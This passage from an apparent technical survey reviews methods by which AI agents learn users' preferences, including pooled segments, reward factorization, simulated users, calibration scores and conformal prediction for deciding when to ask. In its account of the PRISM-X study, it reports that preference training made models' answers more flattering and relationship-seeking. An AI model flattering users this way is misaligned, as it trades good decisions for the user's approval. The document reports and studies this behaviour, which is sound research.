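Adding segments can help, because people with a rare taste can then have a segment of their own. But the agent starts with a low probability that any given user belongs to a small segment, so it needs more evidence to place someone there. Suppose only 1% of households belong to a segment that accepts 20% of offers, and everyone else accepts 90%. After one refusal, the probability that a household belongs to the small segment is 7%. A second refusal raises it to 39%, and a third to 84%. When the segment held 30% of households, a single refusal raised it to 77%. People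 with uncommon preferences therefore have to answer more questions, or put up with more mistakes, before the agent recognizes them.

Asking when a user's segment is unclear protects users like the one whose segment probabilities are 62% and 38%. It doesn't protect the household that accepted two offers by chance, because the model places that household in the first segment with 98% probability. To discover such cases, the agent would have to ask an occasional question even when it is confident, or learn from the user's corrections, and either would slightly inconvenience most users to protect a few.

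Capping the amount of pooling protects individuals more directly. In a study of statistical estimation in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Efron and Morris limited how far a pooled estimate could move from an individual's own data. This reduced the risk to individuals while giving up only a small fraction of the total gain in accuracy. With a cap of two points, the estimate for the household that values renewable power at 12 would be 10 instead of 7.2. Their result concerns numerical measurements, and a pairwise comparison gives much weaker information about a user's own value, so a preference model would probably need several answers before such a cap made sense.

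### What users have to share

Pooling relies on answers from people who may not have expected to share them, and those answers can reveal more than they seem to. A segment in the election data is in effect a political leaning, and a segment of households that never accept long contracts might consist largely of people who expect to move or are short of money. Peters and colleagues also describe electricity networks with up to ten million meters, each sending data every few minutes, and argue that automated systems must process these readings without aggregating them. Such detailed readings could show when people are at home.

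In the mixed-effect model, a new user can benefit from pooling without sharing a record of choices, because a user's membership depends only on that user's own choices, the segment functions and the segments' shares. A company could send the functions and shares to each user's device, which would calculate the membership without sending the user's answers back.

Someone still has to supply the data from which the model learns the segments. The model updates each segment's share by averaging over users, and its function by using a sum of one term per user. Each device could in principle send its own term instead of the underlying choices. This reduces what users disclose, although a term calculated from two or three answers may be enough to reconstruct those answers. If people who refuse to take part also have different tastes, the segments will describe only those who agreed.

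Small segments are again the hardest case. In Peters and Ketter's three-user example, user 2 was the only member with much influence on her segment, so its function nearly matched her own preferences. Anyone who received that function would learn what she likes. Adding segments can improve predictions for people with rare tastes, but it also makes those people easier to identify. A designer could require a minimum number of members before sharing a segment's function, but the most unusual users would then have a model that fits them poorly and an agent that has to ask them more.

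## How do language models learn a user's preferences from a few examples?

Designers of a Gaussian-process model must list the attributes on which options differ. This is possible for tariffs, but emails, itineraries and written answers differ in too many ways to list. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can compare such options from their text. Designers can teach it a user's preferences by putting the user's past choices in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and letting it generalize from them. They can also train a scoring model on many users' choices and describe each new user by a few numbers.

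### Putting past choices in the prompt

Suppose an agent's prompt records that a traveller turned down a dawn flight that would have saved fifty euros, and chose a direct train over a cheaper one with two changes. The agent's language model may then predict that the traveller will pay extra for a hotel near the station, although neither choice involved a hotel. It can do this because its training text contains many descriptions of what people like and why.

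This is in effect a very large but uncontrolled form of pooling. In Peters and Ketter's model, the segments come from known users, and the agent can judge how common a segment's tastes are from its share. The people whose writing trained a language model were not chosen to represent an agent's users. The model may therefore start with wrong assumptions about a new user, and its designers cannot easily inspect those assumptions.

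Researchers can measure how well a model uses evidence by comparing it with an ideal learner. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. An ideal assistant updates its estimate of the user's preferences with Bayes' theorem after each choice. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate such a learner. The model asks a user to choose between films and writes down its estimates of eight weights that describe the user's taste. It then writes down each film's utility and recommends the film with the highest, so a designer can see which estimates led to the recommendation.

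Ordinary prompting did poorly in a test with real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a research assistant's output its users had disliked. The models received six examples and the context available to the users, such as their papers and highlights. The test included two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. The four models did no better than this kind of baseline. The test was hard because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output.

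### Training a model to learn from examples

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model specifically for this task. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, shows the model a few of one user's choices and a new pair of responses, then adjusts the model to favour the response that user preferred. It repeats this for many users to train the model to infer a new user's preferences from a few choices.

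The training data contained over a million preferences, all from simulated users. In the largest test, with 1,500 simulated users, another language model judged how often each method's answers suited the user better than those of the original model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| User's past choices in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
| One model trained on all users' preferences | 72.4% |
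| Few-shot preference optimization | 82.6% |
| The same, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

The model trained on everyone's preferences beat plain prompting without adapting to individual users. Its gain over the original model's 50% was about two-thirds as large as the gain from few-shot preference optimization. Much of what looks like personalization can therefore come from giving answers that most users prefer.

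Increasing the number of past choices from four to eight helped only slightly. On a separate task, writing reviews that matched a user's taste, the method's win rate rose from 78.4% to 80.4%, and plain prompting's rose from 66.6% to 69.1%. For users who combined traits from the training data, plain prompting did slightly worse with eight choices than with four.

Singh and colleagues also tested their model on 50 real people, who first chose between pairs of answers and then compared personalized answers with others on 11 new questions. The personalized answers won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a model trained on varied answers. But the researchers did not include the model trained on everyone's preferences in these comparisons, so the study does not show how much adapting to each person helped.

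### Describing a user by a few numbers

The other approach uses a reward model, which gives each response a score that plays the same role as utility. Let x be a request and y a response. The score for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u,1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x, y).

The functions φ_1 to φ_K are the same for everyone and might measure qualities such as brevity or warmth. The weights w_u describe how much user u cares about each quality. Once the model has learned the shared functions from earlier users, it needs to estimate only the K weights for a new user. Researchers call this form of partial pooling reward factorization.

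Suppose an agent that drafts emails has two shared functions, brevity and warmth, and a user gives brevity a weight of w and warmth a weight of 1 − w. If one draft gains a points of brevity over another and loses b points of warmth, the user prefers it when aw > b(1 − w), or w > b/(a + b). Each comparison rules out part of the range from 0 to 1 for w.

| Brevity gained | Warmth lost | User prefers the shorter draft if | User's choice | Remaining range for w |
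|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | w > 0.5 | Shorter | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 | w > 0.75 | Warmer | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | w > 0.625 | Shorter | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, the range is an eighth of its original width, and the agent can predict choices between drafts the user has never seen. If a shorter draft gains two points of brevity and loses three of warmth, the user will prefer it, because this requires only w > 0.6 and the whole range is above that. If it gains three and loses seven, the cutoff is 0.7, which is inside the range, so the agent can't tell and should ask.

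With three shared functions, there are two free weights, and each answer can at best halve the area of possible combinations. Reducing that area to 1/64, or an eighth in each direction, therefore takes at least six answers. At the 15% error rate in the earlier example, the minimum rises to about eight answers with two functions and 15 with three.

A separate model for each user would need far more examples. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each response by 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model, so even a simple weighted sum would have 4,096 weights to estimate per user. Its method, low-rank reward modelling, first combines these numbers into a few scores shared across users.

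An earlier method, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses one neural network to compress a user's choices into a code, which a reward model takes as an extra input. In Bose and colleagues' tests, the method hardly improved as new users supplied more examples, because the code barely changed.

### Learning the shared functions and the weights

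In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) explain why learning the shared functions is harder than learning a new user's weights. The model has to estimate the functions and the weights together, and different combinations can fit the data equally well. For example, doubling every weight and halving every function leaves all the scores unchanged. Their method, PReF, arranges the observed choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It finds the main patterns in the table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to get a starting point. Further training refines this starting point and penalizes large weights.

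For a new user, the functions stay fixed and logistic regression, a standard method, finds the single best set of weights. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent a user who dislikes what a function measures. Bose and colleagues require weights between 0 and 1, as GaSPK does. Neither PReF nor Bose and colleagues' method can represent a preference for something that none of the shared functions measure.

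PReF also selects its questions, choosing the pair of responses whose predicted score difference could be furthest off, given its uncertainty about the weights. It did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on simulated users, each with two traits out of 14, such as a liking for short answers. PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20, while variational preference learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The researchers call these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction in another. The 14 traits come in opposing pairs, which leaves only 84 possible users. Seven error-free answers could in principle tell them apart, which may be why answers beyond the tenth added little.

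They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to teach the model and then 15 more to test it. The personalized answers beat those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The shared functions came entirely from simulated users, yet they carried over at least partly to real people. But this study also lacked a baseline trained on everyone's preferences.

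### How accurately these models predict new users

Bose and colleagues compared their method with one shared model. In the table, "simulated" means 1,000 artificial users with very different tastes and nine choices each. The summary data come from 20 paid workers with 50 choices each, and the conversation data from 643 participants in PRISM, a study of people's preferences among chatbot answers, with about four choices each. Lee, Kweon and colleagues later ran the method on the same three datasets and compared it with their own, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

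| Accuracy on new users | Shared model (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Shared model (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | VRF (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Summaries, real workers | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM, real participants | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report an accuracy gain of ten percentage points from about four choices, but Lee and colleagues found no gain from the same method. Lee and colleagues used a different underlying language model and retrained all of it, but this doesn't easily explain the conflict, since the two teams' shared models were almost equally accurate. Each team also had an interest in its own method doing well. Until someone resolves the conflict, an agent's designer should not count on a ten-point gain.

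VRF improved on the shared model by 4.6 points with simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points with the two groups of real people. Bose and colleagues created each simulated user by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, which produces the kind of preference that a factorized model assumes. The simulated users also never contradict themselves.

VRF represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights, and the distribution narrows as the user makes more choices. On PRISM, it beat the next best method by the most, 1.9 points, when it had only one choice to learn from. Its confidence there differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model, but it was slightly worse calibrated than the shared model on the summary data with the most training examples.

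Other recent methods revive ideas from older preference models. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes that resemble segments, to help new users who have given little feedback. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates users' shared preferences from their differences, much as Simpson and Gurevych's consensus utility does. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains reward models to adapt quickly to new users and tests them with different numbers of examples. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses no labelled comparisons from the user, yet matched the strongest factorized model it tested to within noise. However, it measured how closely the generated text overlapped with a reference text, which is a weak guide to whether a user would accept a decision.

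An accuracy of 60% to 70% on real people is well below an asking threshold of 85% or 90%. Some of the errors probably involve responses the user found about equally good, and an agent could act only on the pairs where it is more certain. But none of these results would justify leaving most of a new user's decisions to the model.

### Individual and shared training compared on real people

The most direct test of individual adaptation is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, a model trained on all participants' preferences, a model that also learned a few weights for each participant, and a model with information about the participant in its prompt.

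Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but individual weights added only a marginal gain over shared training. One reason may be that the individual data were sparse and two years old. Another possible reason, which Kirk and colleagues point out, is that people with different tastes also tend to ask about different things, so a shared model can learn which style suits each kind of question without knowing who is asking.

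Some participants' prompts contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment status. Others also contained a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past judgements. Differences between these conditions were minimal, so the summary apparently added little. The models tested are older than those now in use, which may benefit more from the same information.

Training on preferences also had the side effect of making both models' answers longer, more flattering, and more aimed at forming a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded this in short conversations, but an agent that learns to please its user this way may not make better decisions for them.

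### Asking questions during a task

An agent can also use a language model to ask about preferences in ordinary words while it works. In *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), an agent prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home. It receives one of eight broad instructions, such as to make an omelette, and has to find the ingredients and carry out every step. A language model plays the user, with one of 16 sets of preferences that the researchers wrote, such as for non-dairy milk or for drinks before food. About 5.5 preferences apply to a typical task, and small programs check whether the agent has satisfied each one.

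Patel and colleagues found that untrained models asked too few questions, so they developed a training method called Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model knows the user's preferences, and a "student" model does not. Training works as follows:

- The student attempts a task, and the teacher proposes its own action at each step.
- Where the two differ, the student sees both actions and writes a question whose answer might explain the difference. If the teacher put almonds on the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
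- The researchers keep the question as a training example if it makes the student noticeably more likely to choose the teacher's action. Otherwise they use the teacher's action, provided it is not too unlikely for the student.
- They then train the student to prefer the selected question or action to its original choice.

The table shows results for users who did not appear in training.

| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
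|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Writes out its reasoning (ReAct) | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Knows the preferences (the teacher) | 0 | 65.5% |

Asking more questions satisfied more preferences, but with diminishing returns. Compared with never asking, the untrained agent asked about seven questions for each additional preference it satisfied, and Reflection-DPO asked about 12. Asking before every action took about 30 more questions for each additional preference satisfied beyond Reflection-DPO's total. Many of those questions were wasted on facts the agent could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. If a missed preference bothers the user as much as ten questions, as in the earlier example with a 90% threshold, even Reflection-DPO's questions bother the user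 slightly more than the missed preferences they prevent.

Poor execution explains part of this. The teacher knew every preference but satisfied only about two-thirds of them, sometimes because it left out a step such as buttering the toast. A failed step counts as a violation of every preference related to it, so an agent can ask a useful question and get a clear answer without satisfying any more preferences.

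A student trained only on the teacher's actions asked roughly one question per task and satisfied 16.5% of preferences, which was worse than never asking. The teacher never needed to ask, so its actions could not show the student when to ask.

ADAPT may also understate how useful questions would be in a real home, because its agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that remembered a user's answer about oat milk could use it at every breakfast.

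### Learning about a user over many sessions

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tested agents that keep such a memory. Over 20 sessions with simulated users, they performed about as well as agents given the users' preferences directly, and sometimes better. This was partly because their memory included when a preference applied and how to satisfy it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Why Bother Me Again?*, with less encouraging results. They studied preferences about the assistance itself, such as when an agent should ask, seek confirmation or act alone. They based four simulated users on television characters and changed the names. Each user had 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and personal life, and went through 99 sessions over four simulated months. Most settings came up in three sessions. Users never stated their settings, so the agent had to infer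 them from reactions such as corrections. Five settings per user changed during the test, for example after the agent had sent a message too early.

The researchers combined four memory systems with four language models. Agents with systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages chose the right setting no more often than agents with no memory. Agents with a system that kept notes in files did better, but applied preferences outside the context they belonged to. The agents also had trouble overriding their default behavior even when they had the correct preference available, a problem that better storage alone would not fix.

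### Preferences applied in the wrong place

Some of the errors with file notes are understandable, because 38 of the 56 preferences in Li and colleagues' test had the same setting at work and at home. An agent that copied a setting from one context to the other would be right about two-thirds of the time. But the exceptions can matter a great deal. For example, a user may let an agent send work emails without approval but still want to approve every message to family.

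Models can also apply a user's remembered preferences where they aren't relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved stored facts about users even when the facts had nothing to do with the request, and that models attended more to these facts than to the request. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalized assistants, describes two related failures: an agent may repeat a preference until the user tires of it, or reveal something private in the wrong setting.

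*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) suggests sorting memories by how much they should affect a request. A liking for Sichuan food should not affect a weather report but may influence a food order, while vegetarianism should determine what the agent orders. An agent that learns only from past orders can't easily tell a mild preference from a firm rule. Ten meatless meals could reflect either, but ordering meat would be a serious mistake only if the user has a firm rule.

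An agent with no memory of a user may guess their preferences from what it associates with similar people. Li and colleagues tested how well this works. When they told a language model which television character a user was based on, it guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly. With only the anonymized profile, which kept the user's personality and way of speaking, it guessed 46.4% correctly, barely above the 45.2% expected by chance. Houlsby and colleagues' results on sushi and films also suggest that personal characteristics are a poor substitute for a user's own choices.

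Stereotypes can also enter through the training data. Singh and colleagues built their simulated users from age, gender and location, and had language models fill in the rest. In their cooking advice example, a video might suit a younger person and a recipe book an older one. A model that learns from such users may predict that older people want the book, and it would look accurate when tested on other users simulated in the same way.

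### What simulated users leave unproved

Simulated users are also more consistent than people. Singh and colleagues rewrote their users' descriptions until the preferences became clear, and discarded pairs of options where the answer depended on their order. Rewriting reduced an answer's average uncertainty from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, a unit similar to bits. If every question were equally uncertain, the simulated users would have gone from contradicting their usual answer about a third of the time to about 3% of the time, well below the rate on the divisive questions in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study. A model will therefore need more answers from real people than from simulated users to reach the same accuracy.

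Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulators gave poor estimates of how agents perform with people. The simulated users in ADAPT don't lose patience, even when an agent asks 22 questions about breakfast, so the test measures how many questions an agent asks but not how much they would annoy a real user.

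Simulations can still help researchers choose between methods. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, and the four models ranked in roughly the same order overall. But the simulated participants predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They also discussed different topics from the real participants, and an answer's position on the screen influenced them more. The simulation was weakest at predicting one person's choices, which is what an agent has to do.

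## When should the agent's uncertainty make it ask?

An agent whose preference model is right 85% of the time will get 15 decisions in 100 wrong if it acts on all of them. To do better, it has to work out which decisions are doubtful and hand those back to the user. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they help the agent identify the doubtful decisions.

### Coverage and accuracy

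Suppose one model is 85% certain of every prediction. Another is 98% certain of 50 predictions, 90% certain of 20 and 60% certain of 30, and gets 49, 18 and 18 right. Both are right 85 times in 100, and both are calibrated. With the uniform model, the agent can only act on everything or ask about everything, whereas the varied model lets it act on some predictions and ask about the rest. The table uses the same assumed times as before, 2 minutes for a question and 20 for a mistake.

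| Agent acts when certainty is at least | Coverage | Accuracy when acting | Mistakes | Questions | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 85% | 15 | 0 | 300 |
| 80% | 70% | 96% | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 95% | 50% | 98% | 1 | 50 | 120 |
| Never acts | 0% | – | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The two middle rows total the same number of minutes because the times assumed here put the asking threshold at exactly 90%, where acting and asking are equally good. With the uniform model, the agent can do no better than ask every time, which takes 200 minutes. The varied model saves 80 of those minutes without being any more accurate.

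The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) recommends comparing models at every level of coverage, since a model that does well at one threshold may do badly at another.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins of similar certainty, find the gap between average certainty and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Both models above have an error of zero, so this measure does not distinguish them.

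Measuring calibration also takes many predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A model that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. A user's first few answers are therefore too few to check an agent's calibration for that user.

Calibration on single decisions also doesn't carry over to a series of them, as Lin and colleagues point out. If an agent is 90% certain of its choice of flight and 90% certain of its choice of hotel, the chance that both are right can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often its errors coincide. With five independent choices at 90%, the chance that all are right is 59%. When one bad choice would spoil the holiday, the agent should compare its certainty about the whole booking with its threshold.

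### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent may be uncertain because it doesn't yet know the user, or because the user is inconsistent or undecided. As in the single-user model, more observations can reduce only the first kind. In GaSPK, Peters and colleagues give the probability that a user accepts a trade-off as

Φ(E / √(1 + V)),

where E is the model's estimate of how favourably the user sees the trade-off and V is the variance of that estimate. The 1 represents the user's own inconsistency.

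Suppose E is 0.5 and V is 0 for one household, while E is 2 and V is 15 for another. The formula gives 69% for both, so an agent with an 85% threshold would ask both. No question about general preferences would raise its certainty above 69% for the first household, because it already knows that household's preferences as well as it can. If it learned exactly how the second household sees the trade-off, it could predict that household's choice correctly about 93% of the time on average.

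For the second household, the agent should ask the question with the highest expected information gain and use the answer in later decisions.

What it should do for the first household depends on why the household is inconsistent:

- If the household finds the two options about equally good, a mistake does little harm. The agent should pick one, preferably the one that is easier to reverse.
- If the household cares about the choice but can't make up its mind, the agent should hand over this particular decision, along with the facts that bear on it. The answer settles the matter even if it says little about the next one.
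- If the choice depends on something the agent can't observe, such as whether guests are coming, the agent should ask about that. The apparent inconsistency is then really missing information.

An unexpected choice can also be a mistake. Peters and Ketter give the example of a user who generally prefers newer storage technology but chooses a recordable DVD over a quantum device. Their single-user model reproduces this choice with low certainty, and they suggest that an agent could ask the user to confirm or revise it. If the user confirms it, the agent learns that the exception is real, which it couldn't have learned by averaging this choice with the others.

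An agent can decide when to ask by considering whether the user already has an answer. This test is more practical than the statistical distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not. For example, Lin and colleagues classify an ambiguous instruction as aleatoric but still recommend a clarifying question, which works because the user knows what the instruction meant.

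The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in a language model. The usual method measures how much a range of plausible models disagree, but an agent normally runs only one model. Applied literally, the method finds no disagreement and classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty due to what the model hasn't learned. Researchers use substitutes, such as comparing several fine-tuned versions of the same model.

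### A score that rewards overconfidence

Peters and Ketter tested their mixed-effect model's certainty estimates as well as its accuracy. For each test prediction, they measured how far the model's certainty was from 50%, and counted that distance as positive if the prediction was right and negative if it was wrong. The certainty score is the average over all predictions and ranges from −0.5 to +0.5.

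Let p be the probability that a prediction is right and q the certainty that the model states. The expected score is

p(q − 0.5) − (1 − p)(q − 0.5) = (2p − 1)(q − 0.5).

When the probability p that a prediction is right is above 0.5, the expected score rises with the reported confidence q, so a model gets the best score by claiming 100%. If a prediction is right 60% of the time, reporting 60% confidence scores 0.02 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.10.

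The Brier score, a standard alternative, is the squared difference between the stated certainty and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also best when the model is honest. It gives an infinite penalty to a model that claims 100% and is wrong. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

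The difference matters when comparing models. The table adds a third model, also right 85% of the time, that claims 100% for every prediction.

| Stated certainty | Peters and Ketter's score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.35 | 0.150 |
| 98%, 90% or 60%, as appropriate | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Always 85% | 0.25 | 0.128 |

Peters and Ketter's score ranks the overconfident model first, although an agent using that model would never ask the user anything. The Brier score ranks the same model last. It also ranks the varied model above the uniform one, because it rewards both calibration and separating easy predictions from hard ones.

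Once it had about four or five choices per user, the mixed-effect model scored significantly better on certainty than one model for all users or a separate model for each. With fewer choices, its score depended strongly on the number of segments. Peters and Ketter conclude that the model indicates certainty only on predictions that turn out to be right.

Their result supports a weaker conclusion. The mixed-effect model's certainty on its right predictions, minus its certainty on its wrong ones, was higher than the other models'. The model was right more often, which can raise this difference, but so can separating doubtful cases from clear ones or assigning more certainty overall. The result doesn't show that the model's 90% predictions were right 90% of the time, and an agent needs that information before it acts on them. Peters and Ketter could have tested this with a Brier score on the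 same predictions.

### Conformal prediction

Designers can use conformal prediction to decide when the agent should ask, even if the model is badly calibrated. It uses N calibration examples, which are past decisions where the designers know the right option. Let ε be the failure rate the designers will tolerate, such as 10%.

- For each example, take the probability that the model gave to the right option and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
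- Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it s.
- For a new decision, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − s.
- If exactly one option remains, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks the user.

Suppose there are nine examples, and the highest score is 0.6 because the model once gave the right option a probability of only 40%. With ε at 10%, the position is 9, so s is 0.6 and the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives three hotels 70%, 25% and 5%, the agent books the first. If the model gives them 50%, 45% and 5%, the agent asks the user to choose between the first two.

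If the new decision comes from the same source as the examples, this procedure guarantees that the remaining options include the right one at least 90% of the time. The new decision's score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten scores, so it has at most a one in ten chance of being the highest. The guarantee holds however good the model is, but a poor model leaves more options, so the agent asks more questions.

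The guarantee covers the decisions the agent makes alone and those it hands back, taken together. If the agent asks about 50 of 100 decisions and all ten failures are among the other 50, only 80% of the decisions it makes alone are right. A designer who wants the agent to be right 90% of the time when it acts alone needs a stricter setting or a separate test.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this method in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. When someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the model lists possible actions, and the system uses conformal prediction to choose which ones to keep.

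In one experiment, a robot arm used conformal prediction to decide when to ask questions while sorting toy food for a simulated person. The person liked healthy food and disliked sweets, but the robot knew only some of these preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule that added up the model's own probabilities, it had to ask at 72% of steps to get about the same result. Conformal prediction therefore reduced the number of questions, but the robot still asked far too often for an assistant that can ask only a few per session.

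In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot's planner asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a weaker model. It reached the target with both. Ren and colleagues assumed that people always answer correctly. Choosing between two named options probably takes more attention than approving a command, but careless answers would still weaken the guarantee.

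Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain after the conformal step. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that turns instructions into formal commands for robots. When several options remain, the system uses a second language model to narrow them down, and asks the user only if more than one option is left after both models. Using a second model is less promising for questions of taste, because it has no information about the user either.

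*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option for tasks the robot can't do. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it doesn't know which one the user wants, so it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it lacks the skill, so it asks a person to show it how to do the task.

### Guarantees for a new user

A 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration examples. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest score (9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up), but there are only eight scores, so the agent has to keep every option and always ask. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 examples, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

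Even nine examples give a weak guarantee, because 90% is an average over all the sets of nine the designers might have collected. About 13% of those sets lead to a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the setting so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling the examples took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

A new user who answers a few questions per session can't supply even nine examples quickly, and the agent also needs those answers to learn the user's preferences. The examples therefore have to come from other users, so the guarantee holds on average over users, and only if the new user comes from the same population as they do.

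An average can hide serious failures. If the method succeeds 95% of the time for 90 users and 45% of the time for ten others, the overall rate is 90%. The ten are likely to be people with unusual tastes, whom pooled models already predict badly. The designers could calibrate separately for each segment, but each would need its own examples, and the agent would have to know which segment a new user belongs to.

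### Language models' stated confidence

An agent built on a language model can prompt the model for a confidence estimate. Most recent tests of this method use questions with known answers rather than users' preferences, so they are indirect evidence about preference models.

*ConfidenceBench* (Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

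The best models may therefore be about as good as a person at this, though a comparison with one volunteer who had a minute per question is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and an agent with that bias would ask more often than necessary. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't rank the models on calibration alone.

Newer models are not always well calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits models that search for evidence before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. An agent that asks the user only when its confidence is below 90% would rarely ask if it relied on such estimates. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clear and mildly overconfident when the evidence was surrounded by irrelevant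 material.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10% of them. Research mathematics is very different from choosing a tariff, but one likely cause of the gap applies to both. A model that selects cases where its confidence is high will select many where its confidence is too high, and an adjustable-autonomy agent selects the decisions it makes alone in the same way.

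Training may be part of the problem. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but their stated confidence largely does not reflect it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Only developers with access to a model's internal workings can do this.

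Longer tasks add further errors to confidence estimates. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent can have a reasonable estimate of its certainty and still fail to use it. Researchers test this by measuring precision, the share of the agent's questions that were needed, and recall, the share of needed information that it asked for.

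*iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that have a history of their user's behaviour. For information that only the user could supply, the best recall was 44.3%, and precision ranged from 60% to 77%. Adding a separate clarification phase made the agents ask more and complete more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

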